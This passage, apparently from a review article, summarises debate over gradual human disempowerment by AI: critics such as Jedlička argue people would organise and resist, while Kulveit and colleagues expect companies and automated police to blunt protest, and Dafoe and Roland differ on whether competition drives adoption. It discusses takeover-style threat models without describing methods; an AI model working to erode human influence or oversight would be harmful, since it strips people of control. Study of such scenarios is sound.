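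One critic doubted that people with power would let themselves lose it this way. Shareholders want to keep control of their companies, and if they had obedient AI advisers, they could ask them how to keep it. This is a good reason to think that some people would keep their influence, but it gives little reason to think that people who own no shares would keep theirs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people who saw their influence shrinking would organise, and that the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and think automated police and armies could make protest ineffective. Neither side can show how strong the resistance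 would be.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe thinks competition determines whether they do. Each may be right about different technologies. A person can refuse an AI companion whatever other people do, but a country that refuses automated weapons has to worry about whether its neighbours will refuse them too.
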